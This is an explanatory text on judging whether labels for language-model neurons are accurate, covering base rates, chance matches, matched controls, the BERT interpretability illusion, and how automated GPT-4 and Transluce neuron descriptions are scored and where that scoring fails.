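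If A and B could only be on or off, their AUROCs would be 0.65 and 0.88. This gap is much smaller than the gap between their precisions because AUROC ignores the base rate, which matters a great deal when a property is rare. For example, an on/off neuron that fires on 98% of the occurrences of some phrase and on 2% of all other tokens has an AUROC of 0.98. If the phrase occurs 10 times in a million tokens, the neuron fires on it about 10 times and on other text about 20,000 times, so its precision is roughly 0.05%.

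Shabalin and Piotrowski met this problem when they looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases. They compared neurons with the units of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. On 1,500 phrases, the neurons had a mean AUROC of 0.988. They then looked at the passage that activated each selected unit most strongly. In that passage, the transcoder unit fired on the target phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in close to 0%. One passage per neuron is a small sample, and some of these neurons may respond to their phrase more weakly elsewhere. But despite the high AUROC, something other than the phrase produces their strongest response.

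Precision has the opposite weakness, since it changes with the mix of texts in the test. Suppose the researcher uses a common design and tests A on 10,000 French tokens and only 10,000 others. A fires on 9,000 of the French tokens and about 5,970 of the others, so its precision rises from 1.5% to 60%. To learn how often A's firings fall on French tokens in ordinary text, the researcher must measure precision on ordinary text or correct it for the share of French tokens there.

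### What keeps a neuron active

Some neurons are active often because their input has a large constant part. Many models add a learned bias b before the nonlinearity, making the activation ReLU(w · x + b). If b is 5 and w · x stays between −1 and 1, the neuron is never off. The same can happen in a model without biases if the average residual stream has a large dot product with the neuron's input weights. Neuron D in the earlier grid behaved like this, with an activation close to 5 on every word. The small movements around 5 may still carry information, and subtracting the neuron's average before colouring the text makes them visible.

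A selective neuron may also fire often because it responds to something common. A neuron that fires only on "the" is active often in English text, but its precision is 100%. The researcher should therefore compare a neuron's firing rate with the base rate of the proposed property before calling the firing rate high.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, measured how often neurons fire in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so they could count any activation above zero as firing. Many neurons fired mostly on the marker that opens each text, so the researchers had to leave that marker out when they looked for neurons that detect words.

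In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics and legal documents. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network, and the layers with the most of them were also those where the remaining neurons fired least often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle patterns such as single words, which are few enough for some to have their own neurons in a large model. A dead neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. Unlike the others, it applies normalisation after each attention and MLP block instead of before, so a small design choice may determine how many neurons are dead.

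Voita and colleagues searched for token detectors among the live neurons in the first half of each model's layers. To qualify, a neuron had to have a set of one to five tokens that together accounted for at least 95% of its firings, and it had to fire at least 95% of the time when each of those tokens appeared. These requirements amount to high precision and high recall. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, and the tokens for each were usually forms of the same word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". This test provides much better evidence than a list of top passages because it covers weak activations as well as strong ones. However, only a small minority of neurons passed it, since a single layer of that model has more than 35,000.

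#### Position in the text

Some of OPT's neurons respond to how far along the text a token is. To find them, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between a neuron's firing and the token's position, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p · log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the length of the text (2,048 tokens), f_p is the neuron's firing rate at position p, and f is its overall firing rate. A neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second has a firing rate of 50%, and its I is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A neuron that fires with 50% probability at every position has the same firing rate, but its I is zero.

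A neuron was classed as positional if I, the mutual information between its firing and token position, exceeded 0.05. This threshold is lenient, since a neuron that fires on 34% of tokens in the first half and 66% in the second would just pass. But some neurons were almost entirely on or off depending on position. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fired in certain ranges of positions, regardless of the text. Together they covered every position, and none was redundant. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had no neurons with this repeating pattern, though some of their neurons tended to fire at early or late positions.

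OPT gives each position its own learned vector, which most recent models don't do. This doesn't seem to fully explain its positional neurons, because Voita and colleagues also found such neurons in a small model they trained without position vectors.

If a neuron responds to token position, its top passages will look unrelated, and a reader may conclude that it has several meanings. A simple check is to add a few hundred tokens of other text before a passage. If the neuron stops firing on the same words, position was probably the cause, although the new context could also have changed the response.

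#### Open gates

Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B's gated neurons between how often a neuron's gate reading is positive and how closely its output vector points along its "in" weights. Neurons whose gates are open more often therefore tend to write more nearly opposite to the direction they read. If the two directions are exact opposites, an open gate makes the neuron shrink whatever the stream contains along that direction, whether positive or negative. So many frequently active neurons may be removing information instead of signaling a feature, though a correlation across neurons doesn't show what any one neuron does.

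### Frequent activity can have a function

A neuron that responds to no topic or word can still be useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last layer that adjust how confident the model's prediction is. One kind is called entropy neurons, after the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These neurons have large output vectors that barely affect any token's score directly.

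Entropy neurons work through the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream is (3, 1, 0). After rescaling, the scores of two candidate tokens are five times the first and second numbers, and the third number has no direct effect on the scores. Dividing the stream by its length of 3.16 gives scores of about 4.74 and 1.58, and the first token gets 96% of the probability. If an entropy neuron adds 4 to the third number, the length rises to 5.10 and the scores shrink to 2.94 and 0.98. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability falls to 88%.

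Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the rescaling change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, much of the effect disappeared when the rescaling was fixed. Rescaling explained about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma, so other routes matter in those two models.

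Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer is one of the strongest. In one passage it was active on the token "Mes", where the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" with high confidence, and it lowered that confidence. A heatmap would colour "Mes", but a reader would find nothing it had in common with the other coloured tokens. When a passage of random web text appeared twice in a row, the model's predictions became very confident during the repeat. Keeping the neuron's activation there from rising above its average for the first copy cut the entropy of those predictions by up to 70%.

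Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text. Every prediction involves some degree of confidence, so neurons of both kinds could be useful in text on any subject, and a low lift for every topic would not be evidence against them.

Sparse autoencoders provide more direct evidence about units that are active often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied autoencoder units, called latents, that were "dense", meaning active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Training pushes latents to be active rarely, so these looked like failures. But when the researchers removed the directions these latents represent and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, almost no dense latents appeared. Removing the directions of an equal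 number of rarer latents didn't have this effect. Dense latents therefore seem to come from signals that are always present in the model.

Some of these signals had an identifiable function. In a late layer, one latent was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 output tokens it affected most began with the letter R. Other latents tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. A third group, like entropy neurons, wrote to directions that hardly affect token scores, and 75% of that group were dense. Removing one latent in this group changed the model's entropy far more than removing random latents did, but removing some of the others had almost no effect.

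Latents in the middle layers that stayed active over long stretches of text were the hardest to give a fixed label. One latent was active on facts about a casino in one text and on healthcare in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened such latents while the model wrote a continuation, then asked a language model to judge which subject the result matched. The judge found 2–5% of cases unclear with examples from the same text, and 53–80% unclear with examples from other texts. The latents may mark whatever the current subject is. If so, their precision for any single subject would be poor even though the model uses the signal. Sun and colleagues do not rule out that the latents represent some general property that is hard to describe.

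These results concern latents, and neurons aren't under the same pressure to be rarely active. But the results show why frequent firing shouldn't rule out a function for a neuron. A high firing rate only limits how precisely the neuron can signal something rare at the chosen threshold.

### Matches by chance

A researcher who finds a neuron like B has usually searched through many others. A p-value is the probability that a neuron unrelated to the property would do at least as well by chance. If none of Llama-3-8B's 458,752 neurons is selective for French and the researcher tests them all at p < 0.001, about 459 will pass. Testing 100 properties this way would produce nearly 46,000 false hits.

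A neuron is especially likely to look selective by chance when the test is small. Suppose the test has 16 sentences, and every neuron fires on a random half of all sentences. The chance that a given neuron fires on exactly the French ones is 1 in 65,536, so seven neurons in Llama-3-8B should separate the French sentences from the others perfectly, and a heatmap of any of them would look convincing.

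Testing on held-out text reveals which neurons only looked selective by chance. On 16 new sentences, each of those neurons should classify about eight correctly. The researcher therefore chooses the neuron on one set of documents and reports its score on another. The split must be between documents, not between tokens, because neighbouring tokens share a subject, an author and a style.

Another remedy is to require stronger evidence for each neuron. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5% across the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B, each neuron needs a p-value under about 0.0000001. This may reject real detectors too. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false hits among the neurons that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which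 the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 · k / 458,752, and accepts the first k neurons. If k is 2,000, the limit is about 0.0002.

Both corrections need valid p-values, which are hard to get when tokens aren't independent. If 10,000 French tokens come from 20 documents, the evidence is closer to 20 observations than to 10,000. Shuffling the labels avoids this problem. The researcher randomly reassigns "French" and "not French" among whole documents, repeats the entire search and records the best neuron's score. After 1,000 rounds, the best score with the real labels should be higher than at least 950 of the best scores with shuffled labels. This accounts for the number of neurons and their resemblance to each other, because each shuffled search covers the same neurons.

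Neuron A would pass all of these statistical tests. If it had no connection with French, it should have fired on about 6,000 of the 10,000 French tokens, but it fired on 9,000. That is 61 standard deviations above expectation if the tokens are treated as independent. With a million tokens, even a slight preference becomes statistically certain, and only the precision and lift show how slight it is.

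#### Controls that differ only in the property

A neuron's activation can be reliably associated with French text for reasons other than language. If the French texts are novels and the others are computer code, a neuron that responds to dialogue will pass the test on held-out text and score higher than every shuffle. The French texts need controls that match them in everything except language, and translations of the same documents come closest.

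*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty of choosing controls with the example of a neuron for politicians. A neuron that responds to anything political will pass as a politician neuron if the controls are names of people who aren't politicians. If the controls are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name will pass, because few random tokens are names. The researcher needs both kinds of control, and others for any rival explanation the heatmap suggests.

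#### A model that has learned nothing

A neuron may be selective even if the model has learned nothing. Researchers can check for this by repeating the search on a copy of the model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on the original and randomised models. A language model described 100 latents from each, then used each description to judge whether markings on a passage showed where the latent was active.

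In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the trained and randomised versions had similar AUROC scores. The gap between them was wider in small models. Scores fell to about chance only when the input vectors were fresh random noise at each token, so that even a repeated word had a different vector each time.

A random network can also have units that respond to particular words, because it still receives a consistent vector for each word. A unit with a random input direction will be more active on words whose vectors happen to point that way, so "responds to the word X" may be an accurate description of it. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised models tended to be active on one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents from the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

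This experiment didn't test MLP neurons, so the effect may be larger or smaller for them, but the same reasoning applies to a neuron's input weights. A neuron that responds to one word is weak evidence of learning unless the trained model has more such neurons, or more precise ones, than the randomised copy. A neuron that separates two senses of "bill" is harder to explain by random weights.

### Classifiers built on one neuron

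Gurnee and colleagues applied several of these precautions to seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and each had between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons. They looked for the neuron in each layer that best predicted each of over 100 properties, including languages, parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people named in a text. They fitted a classifier to that neuron's activation alone and measured its performance on held-out data.

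Their main score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. On the full invented corpus, A has an F1 of 0.03 and B one of 0.78.

The chosen neurons had an average F1 of 0.832 across models and properties, using the best layer in each case. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.573, so a good part of the score requires no special neuron. Ranking neurons by the difference of means worked as well as far slower methods, including one that searches for the provably best choice. Using eight neurons instead of one raised the average to about 0.90.

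#### The French neuron

To test for language features, Gurnee and colleagues used 28,084 passages of up to 512 tokens from European Parliament records in nine languages, including English. The subject matter was therefore similar across languages, which rules out some of the obvious alternative explanations. They still warn that the classifier could have relied on style or topic.

Averaging a neuron's activation over a passage makes weak preferences look strong. If a neuron's mean activation is only a tenth of a standard deviation higher on French tokens than on other tokens, the two distributions overlap almost completely. Averaging over 512 independent tokens would shrink the random variation by a factor of about 23 and leave the averages more than two standard deviations apart. Real tokens aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a classifier that works on whole passages could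 still rely on a neuron that barely distinguishes individual tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the activations token by token. In the smallest model, one neuron was active on French tokens generally, not just nouns or verbs, and inactive on almost everything else. Setting it to zero raised the model's prediction error on French passages by 8% on average and had almost no effect on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%, which may mean that larger models divide this function among more neurons.

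The French neuron also fired on French names in non-French text. These activations count as errors if the property is "French text", but not if it is "anything French". Gurnee and colleagues said the neuron appeared monosemantic but that proving it would be extremely difficult, because any random sample could miss a second, very rare trigger.

#### Reading the errors

Low precision or recall scores can help correct a label. When recall is high and precision is low, the neuron may respond to something broader than the proposed property, or to several things. One neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. When precision is high and recall is low, the proposed property is probably too broad. Another neuron responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones.

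A neuron can also score high under the wrong label. One neuron labeled as detecting the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings. The controls were random tokens from elsewhere in the papers, and very few of those came from headings, so the score stayed high. "Headings and titles" would have been a better label. Matched controls didn't guarantee the right label either. Neurons that almost perfectly separated a phrase such as "social security" from its component words also fired on many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text.

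Some properties had no single neuron that detected them well. Gurnee and colleagues looked for one that responds to false statements, but single neurons did poorly, and they needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. They suspect that even this classifier detected how unexpected the ending was to the model rather than whether the statement was false.

Pythia's neurons are ungated, but the general result has held up in newer gated models. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder units in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on a later collection of 113 classification tasks. The neurons did at least as well in all eight comparisons, and the tasks where they fell behind were consistently those about two-word phrases.

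## Does a label drawn from the strongest examples hold on the rest of the text?

Gurnee and colleagues chose a property first and then looked for a neuron that tracked it, so they could test the match on text already sorted by that property. Someone reading a heatmap starts with the neuron, sees that the 20 passages that activate it most strongly all mention songs, and labels it a song detector. But those passages are only a tiny share of the text on which it fires. The neuron may respond more weakly to many other things, and it may not fire on most songs. The song pattern may even come more from the corpus than from the neuron, as happened with BERT, a transformer from Google.

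### One unit, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the model 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. BERT places a special marker before each sentence, and they used the final layer's vector at that marker to represent the sentence. They call each of the vector's 768 positions a neuron, though these are coordinates of the layer's output, not neurons inside an MLP.

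Unit 221's strongest examples differed between datasets, even though the model was the same. Among Quora questions, they asked what songs mean, including Eric Clapton's "Angel". In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had only the Quora questions would have found a convincing label that failed on both the Wikipedia sentences and the novels.

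To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set held the strongest examples for a randomly chosen unit, the strongest examples for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 coordinates), or random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top examples. A pattern counted only if it appeared in at least three of the ten sentences.

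| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns often changed with the corpus, and the average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random directions looked as meaningful as individual units. This is less surprising given that a layer's output has no privileged basis, and the labels of MLP neurons may be more reliable. But a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence of a feature detector if an arbitrary direction can produce one too.

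The explanation is partly geometric. We can picture sentences as points on a map, with similar sentences close together, and a unit's activation as how far east each point lies. Among Quora questions, the easternmost cluster might be about songs. Wikipedia sentences occupy another part of the map, and their easternmost cluster might be about dated events. The strongest examples from each dataset look coherent because neighbouring sentences resemble each other, but moving east doesn't generally lead to more songs.

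Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this account. A simple classifier predicted with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only the sentence's vector. The top sentences were also more likely to be about as close together as a sentence and its nearest neighbours when annotators had found a pattern in them than when they had not.

Outlier sentences also appeared in the top-ten lists of many units. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers, so they can't be the whole cause. The annotators may also have introduced some of the patterns, since one found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

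Some units did have a stable relation to the text. To find them, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a unit's activation and counted how often each of 915 tokens occurred in each group. In any one corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for between 23% and 30% of unit–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in the same direction in all four corpora for only about 1.6% of pairs. The tokens whose counts changed steadily for the most units were common words such as "can" and "is", which would be hard to guess from a list of top sentences.

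### Reading the whole range

The same idea works for a single MLP neuron. Instead of reading only the top of its range, the researcher divides the range into bands and reads a random sample from each. Here is an invented ReLU neuron, labelled "songs", on a corpus of a million tokens:

| Activation | Tokens | Average activation | Share of total activation | Share of tokens about songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
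| 8 to 10 | 100 | 9 | 2.0% | 100% |
| 4 to 8 | 1,000 | 5 | 10.9% | 80% |
| 1 to 4 | 10,000 | 2 | 43.6% | 30% |
| 0 to 1 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 43.6% | 2% |

A list of top examples would come entirely from the first row, where the label is always correct. Sampling fifty tokens from each band would be enough to reveal the decline. The estimate for the third band would usually fall within 13 percentage points of the true 30%.

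How well the label does overall depends on how the researcher weights the bands. If every firing counts equally, the label fits 5.3% of them, because the last row outweighs everything else. Weighting each band by its share of the total activation gives

0.020 · 100% + 0.109 · 80% + 0.436 · 30% + 0.436 · 2% ≈ 25%

This weighting makes sense because a neuron writes to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so an activation of 9 moves the stream 45 times as far as one of 0.2. The 25% is therefore roughly the share of the neuron's output that falls on text about songs. It is only a rough guide to the neuron's effect, because small additions may have no effect on later layers or a large one. For a gated neuron, the researcher should do the calculation separately for positive and negative activations, which would otherwise cancel.

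Reading the bands shows what else the neuron fires on, but not which songs fail to activate it. To find those, the researcher has to start from the label. A good method is to write minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only one respect. If the label is right, the activation should be lower for "She wrote the letter in Paris" than for "She wrote the song in Paris". It should stay high for "She hummed the tune in Paris", which is about a song but doesn't use the word. Because the rest of the sentence is the same, neither its length nor its subject can explain a difference.

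The most useful minimal pairs are designed to test a rival label. The Quora questions about unit 221 all contained titles in quotation marks, so a researcher might compare "What is the meaning of the song 'Angel'?" with the same question about a poem. If the activation hardly changes, "quoted titles" is the better label. Minimal pairs can only test rival labels that somebody has thought of. A few dozen invented sentences are also poor evidence of how often each kind of error occurs in ordinary text, so the samples from each band are still needed.

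### Explain, simulate, score

A person can read 200 tokens for one neuron, but not for several hundred thousand neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI released neuron descriptions that GPT-4 had generated through an automatic procedure. Most later projects adapted that procedure.

First, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, with each token's activation rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and wrote a short label. Then a simulator, which was also a language model, read the label and a set of passages without their activations. It predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The prediction is an average weighted by the simulator's probabilities, so if it gives half its probability to 6 and half to 8, the prediction is 7. Finally, the program calculated the correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a:

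r = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (s_t − s̄)² )

The sums run over all tokens t, and ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "They met every Wednesday evening" are (0, 0, 1, 8, 1). The simulator predicts (0, 0, 0, 10, 0) from the label "days of the week", for a score of 0.99. It predicts (0, 0, 0, 10, 10) from "expressions of time", for a score of 0.67. Halving all the predictions would change neither score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

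Over 1,000 of OpenAI's 307,200 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI considered most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting, and GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. This procedure is an automatic version of the tests with rival labels.

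OpenAI said a score of 0.8 meant that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior." This does not cover the neuron's behavior at lower activations.

### What happened when high-scoring labels became strict claims

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They read the labels literally, so they took "days of the week" to mean that the neuron fires on all days of the week and on nothing else.

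For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neurons fired on 64% of these. Huang and colleagues also searched a large corpus for strings on which each neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged that the labels covered 50% of them. These rates give an F1 of 0.56, which is well above the zero they got by pairing labels with random neurons, but low for labels that were among the best 0.6%.

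One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

The test may exaggerate the failure because it counted any activation above zero as firing, so a label that describes a neuron's strong activations well could still do badly. Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was −0.1. All of them had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range of scores tends to hide a correlation. Still, within that range, a label that scored 0.95 was no more reliable on this test than one that scored 0.82.

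#### Why the score missed these errors

The score used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The label could get a perfect score in 99.5% of cases even though it is wrong about one of its two years. Random text is a poor test of a label that describes something rare. Huang and colleagues caught the mistakes because they wrote test sentences based on the label.

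#### Swapping activations

They also tested whether the neurons carried the information their labels described. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They replaced the activations of a group of neurons with their values from the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023. If those neurons carried the year, the answer should have become 2001.

On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen by their labels' scores did about as well as random groups, though labels about numbers did better than chance. Groups of neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words did much better, so the neurons held some of the information, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones held it. Huang and colleagues found no task on which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer as expected.

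### A trained describer

Later work improved the scores considerably. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. These neurons are gated, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign got its own passages and label. One neuron had strongly positive activations in passages about the east coast or the eastern Sierra and strongly negative ones in passages about the Pacific Northwest, a contrast that a single list of passages would have hidden.

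The describer wrote 25 candidate labels for each pole after seeing 10 to 20 top passages. A simulator then scored each candidate on 25 other passages, and the best one entered the database. Choi and colleagues had trained the describer on earlier top-scoring labels, which taught it to write labels that score well, and had trained a small simulator to predict activations cheaply. The process cost about $0.046 per neuron.

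They compared the automatic labels with those of a human expert, who labelled 100 neurons and could revise each label after seeing its score. On new passages, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The expert was one of the paper's authors and spent 3.6 minutes per neuron, so 0.55 is not an upper limit on what people can do. OpenAI's labels had averaged 0.151, but the two projects used different models, text and simulators.

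Scores depend heavily on the simulator. When Choi and colleagues replaced theirs with a larger Llama model that had no special training, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.38 for the same automatic labels and from 0.55 to 0.34 for the human labels. The automatic labels still scored higher, but the drop supports Feldhus and Kopf's warning that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the label. Scores from different simulators are therefore not comparable.

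#### A low score may be the label's fault

A neuron can respond to a consistent pattern even when a label for it scores low. The passages that most strongly activated one neuron in Llama's last layer included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, an Italian sentence about black holes and a Russian one about datasets. The describer's first label, about technical or context-specific words, scored 0.04. A label about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one about particular capital letters scored 0.28. But another candidate, which listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" together with a Cyrillic equivalent, scored 0.86.

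Only the label changed between attempts, not the neuron's behavior. If the describer had stopped after one or two attempts, the neuron would have seemed to respond to unrelated topics. Choi and colleagues found that the best score rises with the number of candidate labels, quickly at first and then more slowly. A low score after a single attempt is therefore weak evidence about the neuron.

#### The top of the range again

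Of the 25 passages in each test, 20 came from the top of the neuron's range and 5 were random. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't represent the neuron's behaviour at lower activations. They also found that lower activations can matter, because some of the neurons that most influenced an answer were below their top range at the time. In the same model, they found neurons labelled as biblical that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, which is the kind of error that samples from the lower bands would reveal.

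### Checks on the scores themselves

A simple way to test a scoring method is to damage a correct label and see whether the score falls. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies this test to 18 measures, using units from vision and language models and idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

They represented a label as a list marking which inputs fit it. In the missing-labels test, they erased half the marks at random, which makes the label too narrow, like "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the marks by adding more at random, which makes the label too broad, like "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

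Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the label applies divided by the number where at least one of these is true. AUROC failed because it often missed labels that were too broad, and the difference of means failed because it often missed labels that were too narrow. The most common test with human judges did worst. It checks whether the top examples fit the label, and they fit a label that is too broad just as well as the right one, so "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to cats and dogs.

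#### How the choice of passages spoils a good measure

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether a label's correlation score falls when they make the label too broad. Correlation passed when they drew the inputs at random, with the score falling for 99.9% of real units. It failed when half the inputs came from the top of the neuron's range, as in OpenAI's method, because the score fell for only 60%.

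Suppose a rare neuron is either on or off and fires on 1,000 tokens in a million, and a label covers those 1,000 tokens and 1,000 others. Over the whole corpus, the correlation between the label and the neuron's firing is about 0.71, which shows that the label is too broad. But suppose the label is tested on only 25 tokens where the neuron fires and 25 random ones. The chance that the random tokens include any of the 1,000 wrong ones is about 2.5%, so the label gets a perfect score in most tests.

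A purely random sample of 50 tokens would usually include none on which the neuron fires. The researcher can instead sample each activation band separately and weight the results by the bands' sizes in the corpus. This restores the right proportions, but errors are still rare in the very large band where the neuron is silent, because few tokens there fit the label. Finding these errors efficiently requires searching for text that fits the label, as in Huang and colleagues' test.

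Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units whose function was already known, such as the final-layer units of a classifier, which each stand for one class. They scored each measure on how well it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored 0.88 with random inputs and 0.66 with the mixture of top and random inputs. This test suits units that have an exact label, which many neurons inside a language model may not have.

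#### Vague labels

Real labels are often so broad that it is hard to mark which items on a list fit them. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain the words "related to". One label covers pizza "and related food items", which might mean Italian dishes, ingredients or takeaway food. A generous reader can fit almost any top passage under such a label, so the label can score well even if it is of little use for predicting the neuron's activations.

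The same unit can receive labels of very different breadth. For one sparse autoencoder feature in Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia shows the label "scientific texts" from one model, while another model named a single protein complex and the chemical reaction it catalyses. Passages about that complex would support both labels. A passage about astronomy would distinguish them, but such a passage is unlikely to appear among the top examples if the narrower label is right.

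#### Tests in use in 2026

Some recent papers still use tests with weaknesses that Oikarinen and colleagues identified. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies learned features rather than neurons, gives a judge 10 top examples and 15 random ones and asks which are which. A broad label would do well on this test. *DLM-Scope* (2026), another study of learned features, warns its judge against reading the label too specifically, which further helps vague labels.

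*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a judge compare two labels for a neuron on a passage that strongly activates it. A label may list several themes, and it should win if one of them explains the passage. This rule is fair to neurons that respond to several things, which tools such as *NeuronScope* (2026) also try to describe. But the test doesn't penalize themes that never activate the neuron, so adding themes to a label can only help it.

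*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a harder version of this test. The judge sees ten passages, each of which strongly activated some neuron, and has to pick the five that match the label. A random guess has a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right. Because the wrong passages also come from strong activations, a broad label such as "technical words" is less likely to succeed here than against random text. The test still covers only strong activations, and it is easy when the other neurons respond to unrelated subjects. Using passages from neurons with similar labels would make it harder.

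### Labels drawn from the output

All these labels start from the text that activates a neuron. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) adds labels based on how a neuron or learned feature affects the model's predictions. One method compares the output vector of the neuron or feature with the vocabulary and lists the 50 tokens it promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. The other holds the activation at a high value on 32 short prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns the tokens from either method into a label. Neither method needs a large corpus, so the themes of the corpus have much less influence on the label.

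The researchers tested each label against both the neuron's input and its output. To test the input, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five neutral ones. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. To test the output, the researchers had the model containing the neuron write text while they held that neuron's activation high, then repeated this with each of two other neurons. A judge chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

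On 2,560 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels from top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, and labels from Transluce's more elaborate method passed 89.8% of the time. Labels based on the output passed 71.2% or 74% of the time, depending on the method. On the output test, the output-based labels did better, both for these neurons and for the sparse autoencoder features in the study. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best.

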